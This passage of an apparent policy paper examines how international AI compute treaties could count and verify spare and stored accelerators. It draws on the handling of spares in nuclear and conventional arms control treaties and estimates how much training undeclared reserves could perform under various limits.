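The secrecy argument for counting clusters is weaker than the cost argument. Baker and colleagues point out that declarations of what a company owns are less sensitive than declarations of how it uses its chips, because declarations of use can include a model's weights and algorithms. The location of a data centre could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declaring stored chips would reveal some commercial secrets.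 A warehouse of new racks shows a company's plans to expand, and a large reserve of spares may suggest that its hardware is unreliable. An agreement could protect these secrets by limiting who sees each company's figures.

Defenders of a cluster count can also point out that a boxed chip computes nothing, and that using it in a large training run requires installing it in a cluster, which the owner must then report. This is a reasonable basis for domestic regulation, where a company that hid a cluster would risk prosecution and its own staff might report it. It is much less reassuring between rival states, because the government that should enforce the rule may be breaking it, and the other side would not notice boxed chips disappearing if it never knew they existed.

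A treaty between rivals therefore needs to count chips, at least in large lots. The MIRI draft does roughly this, since its threshold depends on how many chips are in one place, not on whether they are running. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip above 1 H100-equivalent but decided against it, partly because they expect few "loose" chips to remain once states have listed their clusters. That expectation is probably right for hobbyists and universities but less reliable for repair networks, which keep boards in small lots near their customers. Requiring suppliers to declare their total stock across all depots would cover these boards without involving individual owners.

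### Who should declare

One company often owns a stored chip while another holds it. The treaty drafts put the reporting duty on states, which avoids choosing between the two companies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each state is responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction, and domestic law would decide which company has to report. A board that an American operator keeps in a Dutch depot would therefore be on the Dutch register.

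The proposed US rule applied to anyone in the United States and to American companies' foreign branches, so the American reports would have included a cluster that an American company ran in the Netherlands. If states built their treaty declarations from domestic reports based on both location and company nationality, they would count some chips twice.

The texts that make companies responsible for reporting differ on which companies. Scher and Thiergart would have chip owners or data centre operators report, but don't say which should do so when these are different companies. Baker and colleagues would have owners declare their hardware and users declare what they do with it. The US rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. That would include xAI, which owns Colossus 1, and might include Anthropic, which rents it.

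The solution for Amazon's leased chips, where the holder reports them and names the owner, also suits stored chips. The owner should then confirm the figures from its purchase records, because two lists are harder to falsify than one. If an operator says it has 300 boards at a depot and the depot lists 280, the two companies must explain a difference of 20 boards, which hold 160 accelerators. The lists can also differ without any dishonesty if a depot keeps a broken board and sends back a different one, so both companies would have to record the new serial numbers at each exchange.

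Chips in transit need their own rule because the carrier may not know what is in the boxes. The sender could remain responsible for them until the recipient confirms delivery. If this rule were combined with Baker's time limit on transit, a missing chip would be discovered when the limit expired, and the sender would have to account for it.

Resellers are the weak point of any such system. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers around the world. Under current US law, Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what happens to chips after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert them. Foreign resellers are themselves liable, but Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing their chips may be impractical without help from foreign governments. A treaty could require that help. Distributors would report each sale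 they make to a reseller, and the state where the reseller does business would have to find out whether the chips were still there.

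## How arms control treaties counted spare and stored weapons

American and Soviet negotiators also had to decide how to treat spares when they limited nuclear missiles. Both countries kept spares to replace missiles under test or repair, but crews could also load a spare into a launcher (the silo, truck, railcar or submarine tube that holds a missile) that had already fired. A missile outside a launcher is called "non-deployed". Between 1979 and 2010 the two countries tried keeping spares away from launchers, limiting the number of spares, and declaring spares without limiting them.

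### Spare missiles under SALT II

SALT II, signed in June 1979, mainly limited launchers and bombers. Each side could have a combined 2,400 at first and 2,250 from the end of 1981. The treaty counted launchers in storage or under repair towards the limit until their owner dismantled or destroyed them (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

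Spare intercontinental missiles did not count, but Article IV(5) restricted where each side could keep them. At a launch site, each side could store only enough missiles for "normal deployment requirements", which an agreed statement defined as one missile per launcher, so it could not keep spares there. The wider deployment area could hold as many missiles as deployment, maintenance, training and replacement normally required, but the treaty gave no number. The same article banned systems for reloading launchers quickly.

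Another clause limited each side's weapons under construction to the number required by a "normal construction schedule", judged by that side's own past or present practice. For accelerators, the equivalent would be a rule that new stock must match the operator's schedule for opening data halls.

The treaty's "normal" standard would have been hard to enforce because there were no inspections. Each side would have had to judge the other's stores from satellite images and other intelligence. The treaty also never entered into force. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering it. An AI agreement could make the same standard more precise by basing it on failure rates and repair times.

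### START I's cap

START I, signed in 1991, replaced the vague standard with numbers. The treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) allowed each side up to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, including no more than 125 for launchers on trains. A base for mobile missiles could hold two spares of each type. A silo base could hold either two spares of each type with six sets of loading equipment, or four spares with two sets.

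According to a US government analysis published by FAS, negotiators offered the choice for silo bases to fit existing Soviet practice. American bases already kept only two spares. The analysis says the limits on spares were meant to prevent rapid reloading and to stop either side from adding uncounted missiles to its deployed force. It describes the cap on mobile spares as the only provision that forced either side to destroy missiles.

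The cap had large gaps. *START I*, another copy of the analysis, explains that spare submarine and silo missiles had no national limit. The Washington Post reported in 1990 that the accord would also place no limit on American reserves of bomber and submarine weapons, which were typically 10 to 15 per cent of the deployed number. That is a spare ratio of 9 to 13 per cent, close to IBM's buffer of GPU servers.

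START I also restricted where each side could keep spare missiles. Non-deployed missiles could be kept only at the kinds of facility listed in the treaty, and each side could have no more than 50 storage and repair facilities. Most of these had to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for the same type of missile. Moving a missile between facilities could take no more than 30 days. Baker's sketch of a chip agreement uses similar rules.

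Some of START I's counting rules would suit boxed accelerators. A missile became subject to the treaty when it left the factory. A sealed launch canister counted as containing a missile. If a side stored its missiles in separate stages, the first stage counted as the whole missile. An AI agreement could likewise treat a sealed crate as full until the operator opened it for inspectors. It could also count accelerators rather than racks, so that taking a rack apart would not change the total.

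### New START's uncapped missiles

New START, signed in 2010, set three limits for each side, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A side with 700 deployed could therefore keep another 100 launchers and bombers in reserve, an eighth of the total. The US government's analysis, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from breaking out of the treaty with stored systems.

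Under New START, non-deployed missiles were "monitored but not limited in number", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side declared where these missiles were and reported changes. The notification form published by the US Department of Defense has spaces for the facility, the date and the unique identifiers of non-deployed items.

START I and New START had different rules for missiles removed for maintenance. Under START I, a missile that stayed at its base still counted as in its launcher until another took its place. Under New START, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to report the change. New START also required the owner to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, which helped the other side follow it by satellite.

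Inspectors could check spares during two types of inspection, and the treaty allowed 18 inspections a year in total. Type One inspections took place at bases and covered both deployed and non-deployed weapons. Type Two inspections covered non-deployed weapons at places such as storage and repair facilities. Inspectors also used them to confirm that each side had destroyed or converted weapons as it claimed, and could use them to visit sites that a side had removed from its declaration.

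The Hudson Institute's *Does New START Fumble Reloads and Rail Mobile ICBMs* objects that a Russian mobile launcher could travel with any number of reload missiles. The limit on launchers restricted how many missiles a side could fire at once, but not how many it could fire afterwards. The objection is weaker for AI chips, because a stored chip adds no computing capacity until it has a powered place in a rack, and once installed it occupies that place for as long as it runs.

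| | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare missiles | No number, only "normal" needs | 250 for mobile launchers, no national cap on others | No cap |
| Launchers out of service | Within the overall limit | Up to 110 mobile launchers | Within the limit of 800 |
| Spares near launchers | None at launch sites | Two of each type at mobile bases, two or four at silo bases | Allowed at maintenance facilities |
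| Checks on spares | Satellites and other intelligence | Satellites, inspections, identifiers on mobile missiles | Satellites, inspections, identifiers on all missiles |

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). That agreement did not replace the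 treaty's limits.

Neither START treaty tracked warheads after their removal from missiles. The US government had wanted later negotiations to cover these stockpiles. In July 2026 the Russian state broadcaster Vesti quoted Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, as claiming that the United States had confirmed it was ready to use its "return potential", which usually means putting stored warheads back on missiles. Whether or not his account is fair, either country could use stored warheads to enlarge its deployed force quickly now that the limits no longer apply.

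### Soviet equipment east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it on 19 November 1990. In the inventories they exchanged the day before, the Soviet Union declared less than half the ground equipment it had reported in 1988. The figures come from a history of the treaty published by FAS:

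| | July 1988 | November 1990 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 20,886 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 28,572 |
| Armoured vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 28,452 |
| **Total** | **141,780** | **63,870** | **77,910** |

The history lists falls of 27,452 in armoured vehicles and 76,910 in total, each 1,000 less than its own figures for holdings imply. About 11,600 of the items left the count in the three and a half months before the signing.

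American officials at first told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were unaccounted for. Soviet diplomats replied that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asian units or depots beyond the Urals, according to another chapter published by FAS. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* gives an estimate from the time that 15,000 or more tanks were moved.

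Moving the equipment did not break the treaty, because the treaty's area ended at the Urals. The Soviet foreign minister had also listed the moves in a letter to the US Secretary of State five weeks before the signing. By January 1991 American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. FAS's *The CFE Treaty*, a US congressional text, attributes the moves partly to withdrawals the Soviet Union had already promised and partly to its military's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. The moves and reassignments reduced the number of Soviet units open to routine inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

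A separate dispute over equipment west of the Urals delayed ratification. Soviet commanders had reassigned tanks, guns and armoured vehicles to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units, then argued that the treaty did not cover those units. A later chapter published by FAS puts the total at 6,289 items, but the detailed figures in the earlier chapter add up to about 5,500.

The two sides settled both matters in June 1991. The Soviet Union agreed to count the naval and coastal equipment towards its limits and to destroy, convert or modify an equal amount elsewhere, 3,738 items in all. It also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles beyond the Urals, and to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm the destruction, according to FAS's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*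 (1991). Those 14,500 items were less than a fifth of the fall since 1988. The promise was political rather than part of the treaty, but Russia later agreed to honour it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*.

AI chips could drop out of a count in the same ways. A company could ship them to a country outside the agreement, or a government could move them to a military agency and claim an exemption. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for a register within 120 days of taking effect, so chips moved before then might not appear in it. Negotiators could solve much of this problem by asking each state what chips it held on a date well before the talks began and what had happened to them since. For the CFE Treaty, the 1988 figures showed other governments how much equipment had dropped out of the count.

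### SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It required both countries to destroy their spares as well as their deployed missiles, so neither had anything to gain by calling a deployed missile a spare.

In March 1990 East Germany, whose communist leadership had fallen the previous autumn, revealed that it had 24 SS-23s. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have about as many each. Together the three countries held some 70 missiles, about 30 per cent as many as the Soviet Union destroyed. The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty, which did not cover missiles belonging to other countries. The United States accused it of bad faith.

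The new owners eventually settled the matter by scrapping the missiles. Germany did so after unification and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. Slovakia finished in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002, both with American help.

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. The SS-23s are a partial exception, although the treaty gave inspectors no right to search for missiles that belonged to Soviet allies. A change of government brought the missiles to light, and inspectors might never have found them. Sales records offer a better chance of finding undeclared chips. If a state had to declare past exports as well as current holdings, inspectors could ask the receiving country about any large shipment, even one from before the agreement.

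### The treaty rules applied to accelerators

A cap like START I's would need to vary with the size of the cluster. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a limit of 1 per cent would cover the cold spares needed if repairs take 30 days, but less than half of those needed if repairs take 90 days. For a cluster of 1,000, the limit would be too low even with 30-day repairs. Inspectors could instead calculate each operator's allowance from its records of failures and repair times, but operators would then have a reason to exaggerate both.

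Chips awaiting installation are a bigger problem for a cap. START I counted every non-deployed mobile missile towards its limit of 250, regardless of its intended use. If an AI agreement did the same with chips, Amazon's monthly deliveries would exceed any cap based on repairs. But exempting chips awaiting installation would let operators relabel surplus spares as new stock. The agreement would also need a rule for chips above the cap. Destroying new GPUs worth tens of thousands of dollars each would be wasteful when the operator could install and declare them.

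New START's approach of requiring declarations without setting a cap fits accelerators better, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a boxed chip is a spare. Its five-day reporting period would also avoid the 14-day wait in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 25 failures a day could send one report every five days covering about 125 failed units and their replacements. The right to inspect former sites would matter too, since an operator could otherwise remove a warehouse from its declaration and keep using it.

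New START limited launchers but not missiles, because a missile could not be fired without a launcher. The closest equivalent for AI chips is a rack slot with power, cooling and a fast network connection. An agreement could limit the electrical capacity of AI data centres and let operators hold any number of declared chips. But ordinary servers use the same electricity and buildings, so a state could convert a conventional data centre to AI use far more easily than it could build missile silos unnoticed.

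Keeping spares away from the data centre would achieve the least. In a nuclear war, a reload that took days instead of hours might come too late to matter, but large training runs last for weeks or months, and a lorry can cover the 100-kilometre separation in START I in a couple of hours. The rule would also slow down ordinary repairs. A more practical version would let the site keep a few weeks' worth of replacement parts and require the operator to store the rest at a declared warehouse.

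### Differences between missiles and accelerators

New START covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side, while companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This difference in scale affects how much error an inspector can accept. An error of 1 per cent is seven missiles in a count of 700, but 200,000 H100-equivalents in a count of 20 million, enough for one of the largest training clusters. Inspectors would therefore need to know whether the missing chips could be in one place, even if the percentage error was small.

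The CFE Treaty is closer in scale to a count of AI chips, but still smaller. The 141,780 Soviet tanks, guns and armoured vehicles of 1988 are about equal in number to the GPUs in Amazon's expected deliveries for August 2026 alone, at the lower of the two price estimates. Tanks are also easier to see, since a satellite can photograph rows of them in a depot, while a warehouse of boxed GPUs looks like any other warehouse.

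Each missile factory supplied one government, which could order its forces to report every movement of a missile. An accelerator can pass through many companies in different countries, and some of those companies have reasons not to report it. But because the companies keep separate records, inspectors could check them against each other.

Accelerators also break far more often than missiles. A missile can stay in its silo for years, so each removal is unusual enough to deserve a separate notice. A large cluster has failures every day, too many for inspectors to investigate every replacement. They would have to check a sample and look for unusual patterns, such as a site whose replacements far outnumbered the broken parts it sent back.

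Hidden chips become less dangerous faster than hidden missiles do. The SS-23 missiles in Slovakia and Bulgaria still had to be destroyed more than a decade after the INF Treaty. A hidden stock of AI chips loses much of its value within about five years as faster models replace it. If inspectors tracked all new production, an undeclared stock from before the agreement would matter most in the first few years.

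Nuclear material may be a better comparison than missiles for chips in commercial use. As Baker describes, most states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, including what power companies use, and international inspectors check the accounts. But the system was designed around declared facilities, and inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones before they gained stronger powers. An AI agreement with excellent records of declared warehouses could fail in the same way if inspectors had no right to visit suspicious undeclared buildings.

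## How much capacity undeclared spares could hide

If an operator with a million accelerators secretly used 1 per cent of them for training, it could exceed the strictest limit in any of the main treaty proposals in three days, but would need almost eight years to reach the loosest. How much undeclared spares matter therefore depends heavily on the limit, and on whether they have servers, power and a building to run in.

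Baker and colleagues split the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. One is to account for everything that known data centres do, and the other is to find hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips. Spares complicate both, because hot spares sit in known data centres and cold spares can be almost anywhere.

### Ways a reserve could conceal capacity

If a rule counts only installed chips, the simplest way to hide capacity is to leave boxed chips out of the declaration, which is legal. But to compute anything, a boxed accelerator needs a server with ordinary processors and network cards, as well as switches, power, cooling and technicians. At eight to a server, 20,000 H100s need 2,500 servers and about 24 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips. Once installed, the chips would enter the count, so the operator would have to hide the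 data centre as well. The building is the main obstacle, because sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents usually have distinctive cooling equipment.

Spreading the chips over many small sites would avoid a conspicuous building. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates this approach, extrapolating from published experiments on training over slow connections. A secret network able to train a leading model would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that an operation of that size could stay hidden. The analysis also led MIRI to add the memory threshold to its draft treaty. MIRI estimates that the threshold would force an evader to use five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much.

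An operator could instead declare its spares but keep more than repairs require. The register would then include the extra chips but give a false purpose for them. Under the repair formula, a million accelerators with a 9 per cent annual failure rate need about 7,700 cold spares if repairs take 30 days and 22,800 if they take 90. An operator that claimed 90 days when repairs took 30 could therefore justify about 15,000 extra chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, these would cost about $470 million. Like any other boxed chips, they would also need servers and power before they could be used, and inspectors could check the claimed repair times against shipping records.

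Hot spares could do undeclared work while they wait, and they would need almost nothing extra to do it, since they already have servers, a network, power, cooling and staff. Spares can also be busy for legitimate reasons, because operators such as Alibaba lend out idle capacity and IBM runs diagnostic tests on its buffer. To detect undeclared work, inspectors would have to know what each spare was computing.

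Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator of a data centre accounts for its chips' activities, and inspectors check that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A fleet of one million accelerators has 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.97 per cent of them to rule out such a run. If 7,500 accelerators are away for repair at any time, their time makes up 0.75 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours, more than 20 times the permissible margin. Inspectors would have to confirm that those accelerators were out of use.

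A cluster's design can make it harder to run undeclared work on hot spares. Spares are often scattered across racks, and Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't train a model together efficiently. In Meta's design with eight idle GPUs per rack, the other 64 use most of the power reserved for those eight, so starting up the idle GPUs would slow the declared job.

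An operator could take working chips out of the count altogether by recording them as failed. A fleet of one million chips with a 9 per cent annual failure rate has about 90,000 faults a year. Reporting a rate of 10 per cent instead would hide 10,000 working chips, and the difference might not stand out because the rates calculated from Meta's training runs vary from about 3 to 11 per cent. But the operator would have to buy replacements to keep its declared fleet at full size, and find somewhere to run the supposedly failed chips. A manufacturer that replaces chips under warranty also normally expects the broken ones back.

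An operator would gain nothing from this under Scher and colleagues' draft, because it counts broken chips until their destruction is certified. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

Finally, a state could keep a reserve for rapid expansion after leaving an agreement, when it would no longer need to hide anything. The reserve would usually add little, because the state could also use all its declared chips. With 880,000 accelerators running, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 33 days. Adding a reserve of 120,000, or 12 per cent of the combined total, would cut that to 29 days, but only if the racks and power were ready.

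The reserve would matter more if other states disabled the declared data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft allows this as a last resort, and they want chips gathered in a few sites partly to make it easier. Boxed chips in undeclared warehouses might survive, although installing them would take weeks even at CoreWeave's recent speed. A reserve would be even more valuable under an alternative that Scher and colleagues discuss but don't adopt, in which states decommission existing chips and the industry that makes them. They think rebuilding might then take a country a decade or more, but a state that had kept 10,000 working spares would only have to build a data centre for them.

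### A fleet of one million H100-equivalents

The amount of training a hidden reserve could perform is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation, the share of that speed a training job achieves in practice, is 40 per cent here. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The table shows the total for four sizes of reserve, assuming the operator installed the whole reserve in a well-connected cluster.

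| Reserve | H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in 90 days | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 12 MW | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 2% | 20,000 | 24 MW | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 days | 14 days | 4.0 years |
| 6% | 60,000 | 72 MW | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 12 hours | 4.8 days | 1.3 years |
| 12% | 120,000 | 144 MW | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 6 hours | 2.4 days | 8 months |

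Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2 per cent reserve could perform about 20 times as many in 90 days.

The smaller reserves are more realistic for boxed chips, because repairs lasting one to three months require a reserve of about 1 or 2 per cent. The larger reserves that operators report or model consist mostly of hot spares, which a count of installed chips would include. If 6 per cent of the fleet were in boxes, the operator would have about 37,000 more spares than it needed, even if repairs took 90 days.

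The times in the table exclude installation and apply only if the operator takes every spare from its declared cluster. Without spares, and if repairs took 30 days, the declared cluster would be short of about 7,500 accelerators on average, or only 0.75 per cent. The largest training jobs might have to run at a slightly smaller size, but most other work could continue.

Accelerators in the hidden cluster would fail too. At the same annual rate of 9 per cent, a cluster of 20,000 would lose only about 450 in 90 days, but the losses would add up over several years. If the operator couldn't repair or replace any, the 1 per cent reserve would take about 14 years to reach 10²⁷ instead of eight.

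Training would be about 2.5 times as fast under the 8-bit assumptions that Scher and colleagues used for their 16-chip threshold. The 12 per cent reserve would then reach 10²⁷ operations in 97 days instead of eight months. They call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, so the figures in the table are more cautious.

### How the answer changes with the training limit

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above a set limit. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The choice of limit affects the answer far more than the size of the reserve does, because the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, while the largest reserve in the table is only 12 times the smallest.

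If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, about 320 H100s, or 0.03 per cent of the fleet, could reach it in 90 days. The four reserves would each contain far more chips than that, so reducing a reserve from 6 to 1 per cent would offer little protection. Inspectors would have to make sure that almost no chips were missing.

The MIRI draft also has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, because many existing models were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and anyone can download some of them. Thirty-two H100s, or four ordinary servers, could reach that limit in 90 days. A count of spares in a fleet of one million is unlikely to be accurate to within four servers.

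With a limit of 10²⁵, an operator would need about 3,200 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of the fleet. A 1 per cent reserve would still be enough, but it would take a month, leaving more time for a whistleblower to come forward or for inspectors to notice the electricity use.

Most reserves are too small to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, nearly a third of the fleet, and only the 12 per cent reserve could do it within a year. A smaller reserve could still be used to break other rules in the same proposals. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, require a licence for runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, and the 1 per cent reserve could finish an unlicensed run of that size in a month. Both proposals also cap computing speed, Miotti and colleagues at 10¹⁹ operations per second and Aguirre at 10²⁰. The combined peak speed of 10,000 H100s is almost exactly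 the lower cap, and 120,000 would exceed the higher one.

These comparisons would not hold for long if AI research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵. A 1 per cent reserve could train it in 36 days, compared with almost eight years today. The MIRI draft restricts AI research largely for this reason. A treaty that limited only training would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would make a stored reserve more important.

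Scher and colleagues use similar arithmetic to decide which clusters states should register first. On their assumptions, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 1.2 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so they want clusters of that size registered on the first day. A cluster of 1,000 would take 12 days and should be registered by day 10, and one of 100 would take 117 days and should be registered by day 100. This order makes sense for running clusters but less so for boxed chips, because an owner who ignored the draft's ban on splitting clusters could divide boxed chips into small lots with later deadlines. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence and has another version of the draft treaty, acknowledges that registering clusters in stages could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

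### Whether spares are a minor gap

Other hidden stocks could be much larger than any repair reserve. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The 2 per cent reserve in the example, 20,000 spares, is 3 per cent of that median. If inspectors can't find hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, a dispute over the spares may seem a poor use of their time.

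Koopmanschap and Barten also think the main danger is chips that nobody can trace. Epoch AI's figures include 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about one million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is probably too low, because it assumes that owners can't hide chips that have been traced to them. If 1 per cent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a known owner were undeclared cold spares, the hidden total would rise by 157,000. New chips waiting for power could add several million, and operators could describe some of them as spares. But the 157,000 would belong to many competing companies, and only a government could easily bring the chips together.

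MIRI is more optimistic about hidden stocks in general. It expects states to find a very large share of existing chips when an agreement begins, which would leave few to hide. That is reasonable if the first inventory includes warehouses and depots, but an inventory of data centres alone would miss boxed chips.

There is also an economic argument that spares are harmless, based on the figures for stored racks rather than the treaty proposals. If they had the same five-year life as Amazon's racks, 20,000 boxed H100s bought for about $625 million would lose about $125 million in value in the first year while computing nothing. Few companies would accept such a loss for long without a good reason.

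A government might still accept a cost of $125 million a year, which is small for a national security programme. An H100 sells for less once faster chips are available, but it performs as many operations as before, and better algorithms would let it train more capable models. The fall in price therefore makes companies less likely to hoard chips for profit, but it doesn't make an existing hoard less dangerous.

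### Whether spares give useful cover

Scher and colleagues argue that it is worth tracking down all existing chips, even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk comes from the "absolute number of unmonitored chips" and not from their share of the total. The same reasoning applies to spares. If 10,000 chips are enough to break a treaty, 10,000 undeclared spares matter even if they are only 1 per cent of one company's fleet and smugglers have moved 660,000.

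Spares also have an innocent explanation, unlike smuggled chips, which are evidence of a crime. Inspectors would expect to find a room full of boxed boards beside a large data centre. MIRI similarly points out that an evader could collect thousands of GPUs in small working clusters, each below the reporting threshold, and deny doing anything prohibited if inspectors found one. The owner of a storeroom could make the same denial more easily, because its chips wouldn't be running.

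The need for spares explains why an operator has boxed chips, but not why it left them out of a declaration that was supposed to include them. It gives an operator cover mainly where the rules omit stored chips, or where inspectors have to decide whether a declared reserve is too large. The cover therefore depends largely on how the treaty defines what operators must declare.

The two views are closest when the limit is very high or very low. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a reserve of 1 or 2 per cent is a minor gap for the next few years, and inspectors would do better to look for smuggled chips and uninstalled stock. With a limit of 10²⁴, a state could break the treaty using any one of these stocks alone. Declaring spares would then be necessary, but it would achieve little unless states also found most of the smuggled chips.

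The United States and China would probably worry about different hidden stocks of chips. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's computing capacity, so American inspectors would have good reason to look for them first. American companies have no need to smuggle because they can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them. A hidden American stock would more likely come from warehouses, repair depots and data halls still waiting for power, so Chinese negotiators have more reason to insist that declarations include spares.

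## Technical studies of checks on spare and stored chips

Inspectors could confirm the contents of a declared store with existing methods. Finding an undeclared store is much harder because boxed chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on production and sales records. They might also detect when somebody starts using stored chips, but most of the technology for this is still at the design stage.

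### Sampling serial numbers

Inspectors can count a small storeroom in full. In a large store they would check a random sample of the serial numbers on the operator's list. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing or fake, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the probability that all n checks find genuine chips is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need about 59 checks if 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 299 if 1 per cent are missing and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are missing, or roughly 3/f. The number hardly depends on the size of the store unless inspectors check a large part of it. In a store of 800 chips with eight missing, 249 checks are enough, rather than 299, because inspectors never check the same chip twice.

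The smallest shortfall inspectors need to catch depends on the treaty's training limit. The table applies the formula to a register of one million H100s, using the number of chips that could reach each limit in 90 days.

| Training limit, in operations | H100s needed | Share of the register | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (further training of existing models) | 32 | 0.003% | 94,000 |
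| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.03% | 9,400 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.3% | 940 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 32% | 8 |

At five minutes a chip, 9,400 checks would take one person about 780 hours. Several smaller visits work as well as one large one if the missing chips stay missing. If 0.1 per cent of the chips are missing, a visit with 299 checks has a 26 per cent chance of finding a missing chip, and ten such visits together have a 95 per cent chance. But an honest operator with clerical errors in 0.1 per cent of its entries would fail just as often, so inspectors would need a way to resolve mistakes before accusing anyone.

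A sample of GPUs can be much less informative if it comes from only a few racks. An inspector could check 299 GPUs by opening five racks of 72. If the operator had replaced one rack in a hundred with a dummy, five randomly chosen racks would include a dummy only 5 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the inspector would have to sample 299 racks, but would need to check only one GPU in each.

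A serial number on a box also doesn't prove that the box holds a working accelerator. Inspectors could connect some of the boards to a test server and have each chip sign a random message with a private key stored in the chip. Existing chips can identify themselves this way, and the location checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe depend on it.

Inspectors should expect to find few cold spares in the storeroom. The reserve for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators is 800, but an average of 750 are away for repair, so the storeroom usually holds only about 50 working spares. Inspectors would have to visit the repair depot to see the rest.

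Counting the spares on the shelf could also reveal that an operator exaggerates its repair times. An operator that claims 90-day repairs can justify 2,350 spares. On an average day, about 110 of those would be on the shelf if repairs really took 90 days, compared with about 1,600 if they took 30. A few visits would show the difference, unless the operator kept the surplus somewhere else.

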